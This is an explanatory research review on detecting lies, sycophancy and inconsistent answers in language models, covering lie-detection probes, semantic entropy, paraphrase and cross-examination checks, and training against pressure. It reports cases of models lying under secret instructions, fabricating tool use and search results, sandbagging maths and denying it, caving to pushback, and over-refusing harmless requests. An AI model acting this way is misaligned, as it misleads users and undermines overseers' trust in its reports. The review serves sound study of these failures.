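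These tests were easier in one respect, because the researchers kept only lies that a model had flagged when reading the reasoning, and only honest denials that it had not flagged. The results therefore don't cover lies that left no trace in the reasoning.

A much simpler method matched the probe's median AUC of 0.91 across the eight models. The researchers measured the difference between the probabilities the model assigned to "Yes" and "No" as replies to "Did you respond truthfully?" A model may therefore deny lying even when these probabilities indicate that it lied. Most companies' chatbots don't show users these probabilities, so the method is mainly useful to developers.

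The probe failed on a model trained to do badly at maths questions in English and deny it, with an AUC of only 0.63. The AUC rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of the model doing this. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without the reminder, the model may not believe that it has the habit, and they found some support for this with another tool for reading a model's internal activity. But this explanation risks circular reasoning, because if a miss can always be taken to mean that the model wasn't really lying, it becomes very hard to show that a lie detector is wrong.

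### What stress tests reveal

Von Klinski and colleagues tested Cooney and colleagues' "did you lie?" probe on models playing 15 characters who reject basic facts, including a flat-earther and an astronomer who believes the Sun goes around the Earth. In the first test, the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the characters. The probe separated them well on Llama 3.3 70B, with an AUC of 0.90.

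But a detector could pass that test by recognising the character's prompt. The researchers therefore placed both true and false answers after the same character prompt. The AUC fell to 0.33, meaning that the probe usually gave the true answer a higher lie score than the false one.

One reason may be that the probe responds to whether an answer follows instructions rather than whether it is true. In another test, the researchers asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and compared "(13)", which is correct but ignores the instruction, with "[11]", which follows the instruction but is incorrect. The probe usually scored the incorrect answers that followed the instruction higher, with an AUC of 0.14. This can't be the whole explanation, because on Gemma 4 the probe passed this test almost perfectly, yet its AUC with the shared character prompt was only 0.17.

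Perhaps the model also answers "did you lie?" in character. If a flat-earther says that the Earth is round, that is a lie by the character's beliefs. If so, the probe accurately detects when the character is lying, but this is useless for protecting the user. Von Klinski and colleagues did better with a probe applied to the answer without a follow-up question. They trained it partly on examples in which the instructions demanded a wrong answer, and its AUC was 0.98 in both character tests.

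A follow-up question can also produce different signals for different kinds of lies. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested a probe that reads a model's activity after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No". They trained the probe on one collection of lies, tested it on four others, and compared it with probes trained on examples of each kind. The table shows the AUC for a Mistral model at the deeper of the two layers they examined.

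| Kind of lie | Trained on other lies | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| About itself, such as claiming to be human | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The model's activity after the follow-up contains useful information, but the first probe misclassifies it. In the last row, that probe rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies 88% of the time. The figures on the right are optimistic, because a probe trained and tested on one kind of lie can rely on quirks of that dataset.

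Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 28 groups of examples, and their better results suggest that variety helps. Model size also matters. When they monitored AI agents for hidden side tasks, rewording the follow-up shifted a probe's AUC by up to 0.33 on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by at most 0.06 on versions with at least 9 billion. On censored political subjects, a follow-up improved every probe on the larger Qwen models. They filled in the model's reply as "Yes" and then as "No" and compared the two readings, which removed whatever the rest of the conversation contributed to both.

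A lie detector can also raise too many false alarms to be practical if it was trained on a different kind of data from the data it checks. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) found this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, where they used lie detectors to decide which answers needed careful checking during a model's training.

### Lies that stay consistent

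A model can repeat the same lie consistently, as a human liar with a prepared story can, and a search for contradictions won't detect it. Casademunt and colleagues mention an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 that made up a report of search results, knowing that the user couldn't check it. The conversation would have looked consistent as long as the model kept to that report.

In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), the research group Transluce found that an early version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, often claimed to have done things it hadn't, such as running code when it had no tool for doing so. When users challenged these claims, o3 defended them with elaborate explanations. In one conversation it presented a number as prime, and when the user pointed out that it wasn't, o3 blamed a copying mistake.

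Each explanation was consistent with the original claim, so comparing the turns would have suggested that the model was honest and had made a mistake. Checking outside the conversation which tools o3 had would have shown at once that the claim was false.

A contradiction in o3's answers wouldn't have shown that it was lying. When a user asked how o3 had found the number, its earlier reasoning may no longer have been in the context. o3 may have invented details to fit its earlier message, which said it had run code. The later explanations could be sincere guesses built on a false claim. To find out whether the first claim was a lie, someone would need to read the reasoning behind it or ask o3 in a new conversation whether it could run code.

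### Contradictions that are honest

A model that admits to a lie has to contradict itself. Casademunt and colleagues trained models on conversations in which an assistant does this. In one, a dog has eaten a large bar of baking chocolate and is shaking and vomiting. The assistant has secret instructions to play down such emergencies and says there is no need to see a vet. When the owner asks whether that advice was accurate and honest, the assistant replies that baking chocolate is particularly dangerous and that the dog may need a vet immediately. The researchers trained the models only on the second, honest reply.

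Penalizing the assistant for changing its story would punish the better of its two answers and might teach it to keep lying. OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025) describes a way to encourage admissions. After answering, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions, and training rewards the report only for honesty. Admitting that its answer broke the rules therefore doesn't lower the model's reward.

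A confession may still be false, because "Were you being honest with me?" can work as pushback, and a model that gives way easily may confess to a lie it never told. In the chocolate example, the owner also hints at the right reply by mentioning having heard that baking chocolate is especially dangerous. Training on such conversations could make a model more honest about its lies, more ready to agree with suspicious users, or both. Casademunt and colleagues found that this sort of training slightly improved lie detection in the smaller Qwen3 model but not in the larger one, and they similarly suggest that it might make models confess more after honest answers as well as after lies.

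How much a confession proves depends on how often the model confesses after honest answers. Suppose a model lies in one answer out of 100 and always confesses when asked. If it also confesses after 5% of its honest answers, only about one confession in six is true. If that rate is 0.1%, about ten in eleven are true. Developers can measure the rate by taking answers they know to be honest, such as a correct report of what a tool just returned, and asking the model whether it lied.

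## Methods for checking consistency

A consistency check compares several outputs of one model and flags those that don't fit together. One such check is to ask the model whether it lied. Others compare its answers to the same question, to related questions or to different users, or compare what it says with what it does. These checks differ in which causes of a contradiction they can reveal and in how many extra calls (requests for a reply) they need.

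### Asking the same question again

The simplest check is to ask a model the same question several times in separate conversations. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), an early version, rests on the idea that a model's answers tend to agree on facts it has learned and to differ on details it makes up. It compares each sentence of an answer with several other answers, so it needs no outside source of facts.

Two answers can use different words and still mean the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, therefore grouped a model's answers by meaning. They then calculated the semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread over different meanings:

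SE = −Σ p(c) × log p(c)

Here p(c) is the total probability of all answers with meaning c. The entropy is zero if every answer means the same thing. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with a probability of 50%, "Rome" with 40% and "London" with 10%. The entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the first two answers have the same meaning and a combined probability of 90%, so the entropy falls to 0.33.

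Companies don't always reveal these probabilities, but counts can replace them. *HalluScan* (2026) describes a version in which a meaning shared by six out of ten answers gets a probability of 0.6. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues found in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) that counting works about as well as using the probabilities. With ten samples per question, semantic entropy distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that ignored meaning.

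When semantic entropy is high, sampling noise is a likely cause of a contradiction, but low entropy is less informative. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and they warn that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong or is lying.

Models often repeat the same error in every sample. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that such errors are at least as frequent in larger models as in smaller ones. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites an AUC for semantic entropy of 0.88 on errors that vary between samples, but 0.46 on errors that don't, which is slightly worse than guessing.

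Althoubi also switched the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode on and off, and found that reasoning makes a model's errors more alike. On one set of maths problems, two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model matched 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off. The match rate rose with reasoning in all ten such comparisons. The models made fewer errors when they reasoned, but resampling was less likely to expose the errors that remained.

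An earlier error can also make a later one harder to detect. In long answers from small Qwen3 models, Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that semantic entropy on a false claim was about 30% lower when the claim directly followed another false claim than when it was the first in a run. The same may happen across turns, so it seems safer to resample in a new conversation than in one that already contains a mistake.

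Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how strong agreement is as evidence. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions in their original form and in three variants, which they made using ten kinds of change such as rewording, translation and reordering the options. The table shows how many of the 23,170 tests had each result.

| | Answers agreed | Answers varied |
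|---|---|---|
| Model was right | 19,579 | 1,577 |
| Model was wrong | 1,213 | 801 |

The answers varied in 40% of the tests where the model was wrong and 7% of those where it was right, a likelihood ratio of about 6 in favour of an error. They agreed in 93% of the tests where the model was right and 60% of those where it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5 in favour of a right answer. Checking consistency on questions like these can therefore give a useful warning of errors, but it provides only weak evidence that an answer is right.

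Newer methods use a second model to catch errors that the first model repeats consistently. *SAC3* (2023) was an early example and also reworded the questions. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combines the spread of a model's own answers with how far they differ in meaning from other models' answers, which worked better than resampling alone. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) runs the answer through a second model and measures how improbable the text is under that model, without resampling.

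These methods can suggest which of two contradictory answers is wrong, but they don't explain why the model changed its answer. They also work less well when the models make the same mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude were both consistently wrong roughly 3.5 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

No single hallucination detector is best for every task and model. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found that their performance depended on both. Gathering the evidence, such as extra samples, often used most of the resources.

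### Rephrasing the question

Another check is to ask the same question in different words. This takes one call for each wording, plus more calls to write and verify the paraphrases. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models this way on factual and mathematical questions. To rule out most sampling noise, they had the models always choose the most likely token. A model's average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points, even though many individual answers got better or worse. In the worst case, 23% of questions got a different verdict (right, wrong or not attempted) in their original wording than in most of the paraphrases, and 47% of the sets contained conflicting results.

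A paraphrase can accidentally change the question, so a different answer may be correct. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write the paraphrases and discarded any that were nearly identical to the original. They kept a paraphrase only if a judge model found that it asked for the same information and a second classifier found that each version implied the other. Human annotators agreed with these checks on 92% to 98% of pairs.

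The same team compared rewording with resampling in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026). On questions about common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed. Rewording had the larger effect in 11 of 12 such comparisons.

Users seldom repeat a question word for word from one turn to the next, so a model may change its answer after an objection partly because the user also reworded the question. An evaluator can check for this by sending the new wording without the objection. If the answer still changes, the cause is closer to sampling noise than to capitulation, although resampling the original wording wouldn't have revealed it.

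### Cross-examination

A model's explanation implies other claims, which follow-up questions can test. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a multiple-choice question, a model's answer and its explanation. The system breaks the question and explanation into short statements, looks for connected ones and turns them into yes/no questions. It also works out how a consistent model would answer them.

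In one example, two guests are at a charity dinner, one donating items for auction and the other handing out flyers, and the question is "Who is giving?" The model generated an explanation that the first guest was giving items and the second was giving information, then selected the second. The system's follow-up question was whether donating items is giving. Because the model had not selected the guest who was donating, the expected answer was "no", and a "yes" would reveal a contradiction.

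Eight annotators rated the system's questions. In the best version, 45% got the top rating, meaning the question could reveal a contradiction and its expected answer was correct. In another 30% of cases, the system failed to produce a question or an expected answer. When a language model wrote the questions without the intermediate steps, 38% got the top rating. Although it rarely failed outright, more than half of its questions looked usable but were of lower quality, which makes them harder to filter out automatically than failures.

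These results are a weak test of the method because they come from 20 explanations by one old model and measure the quality of the questions rather than how many contradictions the questions exposed. Villa and colleagues also couldn't rule out that some inconsistent replies were sampling noise. Repeating each follow-up would help check this but would require more calls.

Cross-examination can show that an explanation doesn't support the answer it came with. This is useful after a reversal, when a model often gives a reason for its new answer. If the model rejects that reason when asked about it separately, the reason probably didn't cause the change. The follow-up should go in a separate branch of the conversation, because a question that expresses doubt can act as pushback. Cross-examination won't catch a model that defends a false claim with consistent details.

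### Logical checks

Some answers must fit together whatever the facts are. The probability that a claim is true and the probability that it is false must add up to 1:

P(A) + P(not A) = 1

Suppose a model gives a 70% chance in one conversation that a new bridge will open by June, and a 45% chance in another that it won't. These add up to 115%, so at least one figure is wrong.

The check takes two calls and doesn't require knowing when the bridge will open. It can also suggest a cause for the inconsistency. If the model overestimates whatever each question proposes by the same amount, both figures are too high by half the excess, or 7.5 points, and the corrected figures are 62.5% and 37.5%. But sampling noise could also produce a total of 115%, so both questions need repeating. A total of 100% doesn't show that either figure is accurate.

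Other checks use more of the rules of probability. For example, the probability a model gives to the bridge opening by June with no toll shouldn't exceed the probability it gives to the bridge opening by June. The Martingale Score is a related check on successive answers that tests whether changes in a model's beliefs are predictable.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, checked whether seven models' answers fitted Bayes' rule. They showed each model part of a patient's record and measured the probability it gave to diabetes, then revealed the rest and measured the probability again. They also asked how likely the newly revealed data would be with and without diabetes, because those two likelihoods determine how far the first probability should move.

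The second probability was typically far from the value implied by the model's other figures, by about 24 points for a small Llama model and 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For six of the seven models, it also predicted the diagnosis less well than the first. The researchers read these probabilities from a one-letter answer given without any reasoning, so the models might do better if they could reason first. The check also doesn't show which figure is wrong. A model may judge the patient sensibly but be poor at estimating how common a set of blood readings is.

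### Comparing words with actions

Pal and colleagues also tested whether models act on the probabilities they state. They used 366 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. Each model first gave a probability, then saw the market's probability and placed a bet. In one version, the instructions asked for the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of the model's money. When the model's probability *p* is higher than the market's probability *m*, the best share of its money to bet on "yes" is:

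(p − m) / (1 − m)

A model that gives an event a 60% chance when the market price implies 45% should bet about $27 out of $100 on "yes" and nothing on "no".

The models bet on the side favoured by their own stated probabilities at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side more than half the time. In a control test using a fair coin and odds that favoured one side, all but a small Gemma model chose the right side every time, so most of them understood the task.

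Even if seeing the market's figure changed what the models believed, that alone doesn't explain the wrong-way bets, since a model that moves from 60% partway towards the market's 45% should still bet on "yes". Noise could explain some of them, because an estimate that is close to the market's and varies between runs will sometimes fall on the other side. It probably doesn't explain all of them, since Pal and colleagues found that the bets were fairly stable across the two versions of the task.

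A follow-up task can test whether a reversal goes beyond words. Suppose a model says that a shop closes at six, then agrees with a user who insists that it closes at five. If the model then plans a visit for half past five, it has probably agreed without changing the belief that guides its plans. The test takes only one more call to the model, but a careless planning mistake could produce the same result, so the test is worth repeating.

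### Changing the user

If a model's answer depends on who is asking, changing the user should reveal this. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, tested 13 assistants on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, including the death penalty, free will and vaccines. Another model played a user who was undecided, agreed with a claim or disagreed with it. The user pressed the assistant for its opinion in one set of conversations and argued a case without asking its opinion in the other. A judge model then classified the assistant's last reply as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or refusing.

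The researchers counted an assistant as sycophantic on a topic if it sided with both of two users with opposing views. The median rate was 50% when users asked for an opinion and 79% when they argued. When users argued, Llama 4 Maverick mirrored them on 95% of topics, Kimi K2 on 24% and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 8%.

Part of this mirroring may be a rational response to the arguments, but that explanation is weaker for the assistants that sided with users who argued against evolution or vaccines.

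The method requires many model calls. Each conversation has five messages from the simulated user, five replies and one judgement, so testing one topic with three users takes 33 calls. The results for single topics are also noisy. When the researchers reran 148 conversations with the same settings, only 79% of the verdicts stayed the same. Averages over many topics are more reliable.

### How a judge decides that two answers conflict

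Most of these checks need to decide whether two free-text answers conflict. One option is a small classifier, like the one Welleck and colleagues used, that detects whether one text implies or contradicts another. To calculate semantic entropy, Kuhn and colleagues used such a classifier to group two answers together only if each implied the other. They attached the question to each answer, because "Paris" is not a complete claim without a question such as "What is the capital of France?" On a sample they labelled by hand, the classifier was 92.7% accurate for one set of questions and 95.5% accurate for another.

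Two answers can fail this test without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that sometimes said a television service launched "on 1 October 1998" and sometimes "in 1998". The exact date implies the year but not vice versa, so the method put the two answers in separate groups and wrongly rated the model as uncertain. A search for contradictions should flag only pairs that can't both be true.

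Small error rates also add up. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so a judge that wrongly flags 5% of pairs as conflicting would report about two conflicts among ten answers that all mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons by checking each new answer against only one member of each existing group.

Longer replies usually need a language model to judge them. When Nogueira and colleagues had four models judge 300 conversations, all four agreed on 70% and at least three agreed on 91%. One judge gave the same verdict 92% of the time after the researchers reworded its instructions. The judges disagreed mainly about whether a reply was neutral or leaned to one side. Misjudging this can make consistent replies look contradictory or hide a real contradiction, for example if a judge reads a cautious first answer as a firm "yes".

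Comparing two turns also gives the judge two chances to make a mistake. If it misreads 8% of replies and its errors are independent, it will misread at least one reply in about 15% of pairs. Researchers therefore still need to check some verdicts by hand.

### Diagnosing one reversal

Rerunning a conversation with one part changed can help explain why a model reversed a particular answer. Suppose a user asks how to wash a cast-iron pan. The model says a little washing-up liquid is fine, but the pan shouldn't soak. The user replies, "That's wrong. I've cooked for thirty years, and soap contains lye, which strips the seasoning" (the layer of baked-on oil that protects the pan). The model apologises and says never to use soap.

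The user's message combines pressure with an argument. The argument is out of date, because modern washing-up liquid doesn't contain lye, but it might still have persuaded the model.

The first step is to rerun the conversation unchanged, from the objection onwards, to see how often the model reverses itself. Then there are four variations to try:

- **Fresh conversation.** Ask the original question without the earlier messages or any instructions from the developer.
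- **Pushback removed.** Keep everything up to the first answer, then ask the question again neutrally.
- **Opposite pushback.** Object just as forcefully from the other side: "That's wrong. I've cooked for thirty years, and a pan has to soak overnight to get the grease out."
- **Argument without pressure.** Write, "I've read that soap contains lye, which strips the seasoning. Does that affect your answer?"

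Testing the opposite pushback on a yes/no question requires a conversation in which the model first gave the other answer. It's better to find one among the fresh runs than to write that answer for the model, because the model may abandon an inserted answer more readily than its own.

The table shows how often each cause should produce the second answer, "never use soap".

| Cause of the reversal | Fresh conversation | Pushback removed | Opposite pushback | Argument without pressure |
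|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Model rechecks and finds an error | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Often |
| User's argument persuades the model | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Often |
| Capitulation | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely, as it now favours soaking | Less often than with pressure |
| Drift | Rarely | Often | Often | Often |
| Manipulation | Rarely | Varies | Varies | Varies |
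| Lie in the first answer | Often | Rarely | Unclear | Unclear |
| Lie in the second answer | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely, as it now favours soaking | Less often than with pressure |

The row for a lie in the first answer assumes that the developer's instructions gave the model a reason to lie, for instance because the chatbot's owner sells washing-up liquid. The row for a lie in the second answer assumes that the model gave in to pressure while still representing its first answer as true.

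Suppose the model answers "never use soap" in 80% of the unchanged reruns, 4% of the fresh conversations and 6% of those without pushback. With the opposite pushback, it usually recommends soaking. With the argument alone, it answers "never use soap" 30% of the time. About 6 of the 80 percentage points would have occurred without any objection. The argument adds 24 and the pressure another 50, so capitulation is the main cause. This subtraction assumes that the two effects are additive, but pressure may also make a weak argument more effective. Sending the pressure without the argument would help to check that.

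These differences are hard to measure with few runs. If the true rates are 10% and 40%, the margin of error on the difference is about 36 points with ten runs of each version, and about 16 points with 50. Fifty runs of the original and each variation would take 250 replies, plus the judge's calls.

Testers also can't assume that removing the pressure will make a model steadier. Nogueira and colleagues' assistants mirrored users more often when the users argued than when they demanded an opinion, although the arguments also grew more forceful. Pal and colleagues challenged three small models with five phrases, from "Please reconsider" to "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect", and found no clear link between the strength of the wording and how often the models kept their answers.

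Drift and rechecking look similar in several columns. Deleting the unrelated earlier messages, while keeping the question and the first answer, should separate them.

Rerunning the conversation can't distinguish some causes, no matter how often it is repeated. Capitulation and a lie in the second answer produce the same results, because they differ only in what the model represents as true when it gives way. Probes and other lie detectors have had mixed success in measuring this. A lie in the first answer can also look like an honest answer if the developer's instructions contained relevant information, such as the pan's special coating.

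The tests can show that an argument changed the model's answer, but someone still has to judge whether the argument was good. They also can't show what the user intended, since every rerun would give the same results whether the cook was sincere or manipulating the model.

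## The costs of penalising inconsistency

When a consistency check flags a reversal, a company can refuse the request, stop the conversation or suspend the account. If the flag is mistaken, this harms a user who did nothing wrong. The company can also train its model to reverse itself less often, but the model may then keep answers it should change.

### What happens to wrongly flagged users

Suppose a carer asks a chatbot how many sleeping tablets would be dangerous for an 80-year-old, and the chatbot refuses. The carer explains that a doctor has just doubled a parent's prescription, and the chatbot then gives the safe limits. A detector that looks for refusals followed by compliance could flag this as a jailbreak. The company might then cut the answer short, have an employee read the conversation, or suspend the carer's account. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026),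 for example, lists account enforcement among the company's safeguards.

Some of these responses do much more harm than others, so they need stronger evidence. If p is the probability that a flag is correct, acting on it does more good than harm only if:

p × harm prevented > (1 − p) × harm to an honest user

In the earlier example, where manipulation was rare, even a good detector flagged about 22 ordinary conversations for every manipulated one. Suspending accounts on that evidence makes sense only if stopping one manipulator prevents more than about 22 times the harm of locking out one honest user. That could be true of someone seeking help with a weapon, but hardly of a pupil who tricks a homework tutor.

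Wrongful refusals are easier to measure than wrongful suspensions, because researchers can send a model harmless requests and count how many it answers. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) did this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash after training it to respond to a harmful request the same way with or without jailbreak text around it. They used harmless requests that sound dangerous, similar to "How do I kill a frozen program?"

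| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that succeeded, ClearHarm test | 67.8% | 2.9% |
| Jailbreaks that succeeded, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% |

On the last test, refusals of harmless requests rose from about 2% to 27%. The two harmless sets contained only 86 and 105 requests, so the smaller drop on XSTest is uncertain. Ordinary users would be refused less often than in these tests, because most of their requests don't sound dangerous.

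The same method caused a much smaller increase in unnecessary refusals on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. Successful jailbreaks on ClearHarm fell from 76% to 11%, while the share of harmless requests the model answered stayed at 93% on XSTest and fell from 97% to 89% on WildJailbreak. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests that sound dangerous would reduce the unnecessary refusals. They left such examples out to compare the training methods in isolation.

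False alarms can also interfere with honest corrections. Suppose a chatbot tells a forager that a mushroom is edible, then says it is poisonous once the forager mentions its white gills. If the app marks the second answer as inconsistent, the forager may go back to trusting the first, and it would be even worse if the app restored the first answer automatically.

Tran's results suggest roughly how a rule against changing answers would affect accuracy. When a user objected and stated an answer, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 80% of its wrong answers if the user was right, and gave up 25% of its right answers if the user was wrong. Blocking every change would prevent both the corrections and the new errors, so it would improve accuracy only if mistaken objections to right answers were more than three times as common as correct objections to wrong ones.

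### Training a model to resist pressure

A developer could instead train the model to hold its ground. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured what this does to honest corrections in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They first asked a model a question without any comment from a user. Then they sent one of three messages:

- **Pressure:** "I think the answer is", followed by a wrong answer and "Are you sure?"
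- **Evidence:** "Here is a reference note", followed by a text that supports the right answer.
- **Evidence from the user:** "I think", followed by the same text.

They calculated two rates:

unsupported yielding = right answers that pressure made wrong / all right first answers

rational updating = wrong answers that evidence made right / all wrong first answers

The questions came from four datasets: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), PopQA (obscure people, places and works), AQuA (mathematical word problems) and EX-FEVER (claims to judge true or false). The evidence was usually a Wikipedia extract, an explanation or a worked solution. The table shows the average rates for four open models before any extra training.

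| Model | Yielding to pressure | Updating on a reference note | Updating on the user's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Every model accepted the evidence less often when it was presented as the user's own opinion. The results behind the averages also varied widely by subject. Reference notes corrected only 7% to 17% of wrong answers about misconceptions, but 80% to 87% of those on EX-FEVER. Under pressure from an unsupported opinion, the Llama and Gemma models abandoned 91% to 97% of their right answers on EX-FEVER, a higher rate than that at which evidence corrected wrong ones.

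The pressure message contains no evidence, but it suggests a wrong answer. Earlier experiments found that a suggested answer can have a large effect by itself, so these yielding rates combine the effects of expressing doubt and suggesting an answer.

Ma and colleagues then trained the models with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of replies to the same conversation and makes the preferred reply more likely. One set of pairs favoured keeping a right answer under pressure, another favoured correcting a wrong answer when given evidence, and a third combined the two. The table shows the percentage-point changes for Llama-3.1 on three of the datasets. Training worked as intended where yielding fell and updating rose.

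| Dataset | Trained to | Yielding | Updating, reference note | Updating, user's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EX-FEVER | Resist pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| EX-FEVER | Accept evidence | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| EX-FEVER | Do both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| AQuA | Resist pressure | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| AQuA | Accept evidence | +11.7 | +15.0 | −3.0 |
| AQuA | Do both | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |
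| PopQA | Resist pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| PopQA | Accept evidence | −26.4 | +11.5 | +18.8 |
| PopQA | Do both | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |

The first row shows the harm most clearly. Before training to resist pressure, Llama-3.1 yielded about 91% of the time on similar EX-FEVER questions and corrected about 80% of its wrong answers after a reference note. After the training, it would still have given up more than half of its right answers, but would have accepted only about a quarter of the sound corrections. When the evidence came from the user, it would have accepted fewer than one in ten.

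Across the four models and four datasets, training against pressure reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations. In nine of those 12, at least one measure of updating got worse. In the other four combinations, all with Qwen3, the yielding rate rose by between 4.5 and 17.4 points. Qwen3 had yielded least before the training, which left it less room to improve but doesn't explain why it got worse.

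The results for training on both goals are more encouraging than the paper's title suggests. Both behaviours improved in nine of the 16 combinations, including Llama-3.1 on EX-FEVER, where training on resistance alone had done so much damage. The scoring was also strict enough that Gemma's joint training on EX-FEVER counted as a trade-off because updating on reference notes fell by half a point, even though yielding fell by 15 points and updating on the user's evidence rose by 5.

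The trade-off also appeared when the researchers trained the models to imitate only the preferred replies. Training against pressure in this way did reduce Qwen3's yielding on three datasets, so the earlier failure may have come from the training method rather than its goal. But it also lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1's first answers on EX-FEVER, given before any user had objected, by 14 points.

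All four models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may separate pressure from evidence more easily. The evidence also always supported the right answer, so a model that believed every reference note would get a perfect updating score. The experiment therefore can't distinguish careful updating from gullibility, though including some false notes would help.

### Why yielding and updating change together

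Ma and colleagues suspected that the same parts of a model produce both behaviours. To test this, they estimated how much each neuron and attention head (a component that moves information between words) affected the model's preference for the right answer:

m = log [P(right answer) / P(wrong answer)]

influence = average of (activity with the message − activity without it) × (change in m per unit of activity)

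On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons with the most influence on yielding were also among the 50 with the most influence on updating, depending on the model. For attention heads, the overlap was 26 to 35 out of 50. Two random lists of 50 neurons would have almost none in common.

These components do affect the answers. On PopQA, the researchers copied the activity of the 5,000 most influential components from a run with a message containing pressure or evidence into a run without that message. This reproduced 63% to 85% of the message's effect on the model's preference. Pressure and evidence also changed the models' internal activity in similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, and its average ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across combinations of model and dataset.

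The shared activity could explain why training against one behaviour weakens the other. But the comparison runs, which had no pressure or evidence, also had no second message, so some of the shared activity may come from reading any follow-up and answering again. Comparing against a neutral message, such as "Please answer once more", would show how much of it concerns changing an answer.

The researchers also tried to control the behaviours separately by adjusting the models' activity directly. They removed the part of the yielding direction that pointed the same way as the updating direction, and vice versa. They called a setting selective if it improved both measures of updating without increasing yielding. Separating the directions raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36.

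The gains were modest. Llama-3.1's best setting reduced yielding by 9.4 points and raised updating in response to reference notes by 4.5 points and to the user's evidence by 1.5. The test had only 120 questions, so Llama-3.2's best result (4.4 points less yielding and 1.3 points more updating) means it gave up about two fewer right answers and corrected about one more wrong answer. The largest improvement, on Gemma, came without separating the directions. So it's too early to say that separating them is the solution.

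### Teaching models when to accept persuasion

An earlier experiment had more success with training on both goals. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small models debate trivia questions. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative messages. Some argued from logic, emotion or authority, while others resisted or accepted the other model's argument. This produced a tree of possible conversations, in which each message got a score:

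score = 1 if its answer is right, otherwise 0, plus the scores of all the replies directly below it

Even a reply that only said "I disagree" could therefore score highly if it led the conversation to the right answer later. The researchers trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two alternative replies, using equal numbers of examples of resistance and acceptance. They called this persuasion-balanced training and compared it with training on either kind alone.

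| Llama-3.1-70B | Keeps right answers | Accepts right corrections | Accuracy before and after "Are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.5% | 61.5% | 73.1% → 40.1% |
| Trained only to resist | 50.7% | 13.7% | 43.9% → 43.5% |
| Trained only to accept | 41.7% | 66.2% | 65.2% → 55.7% |
| Balanced training | 80.4% | 68.7% | 73.2% → 73.4% |

A low rate of reversals can be misleading. The accuracy of the model trained only to resist hardly fell when a user questioned it, but the model was right less than half the time to begin with and rejected most valid corrections. In some training runs, it learned to refuse to answer at all.

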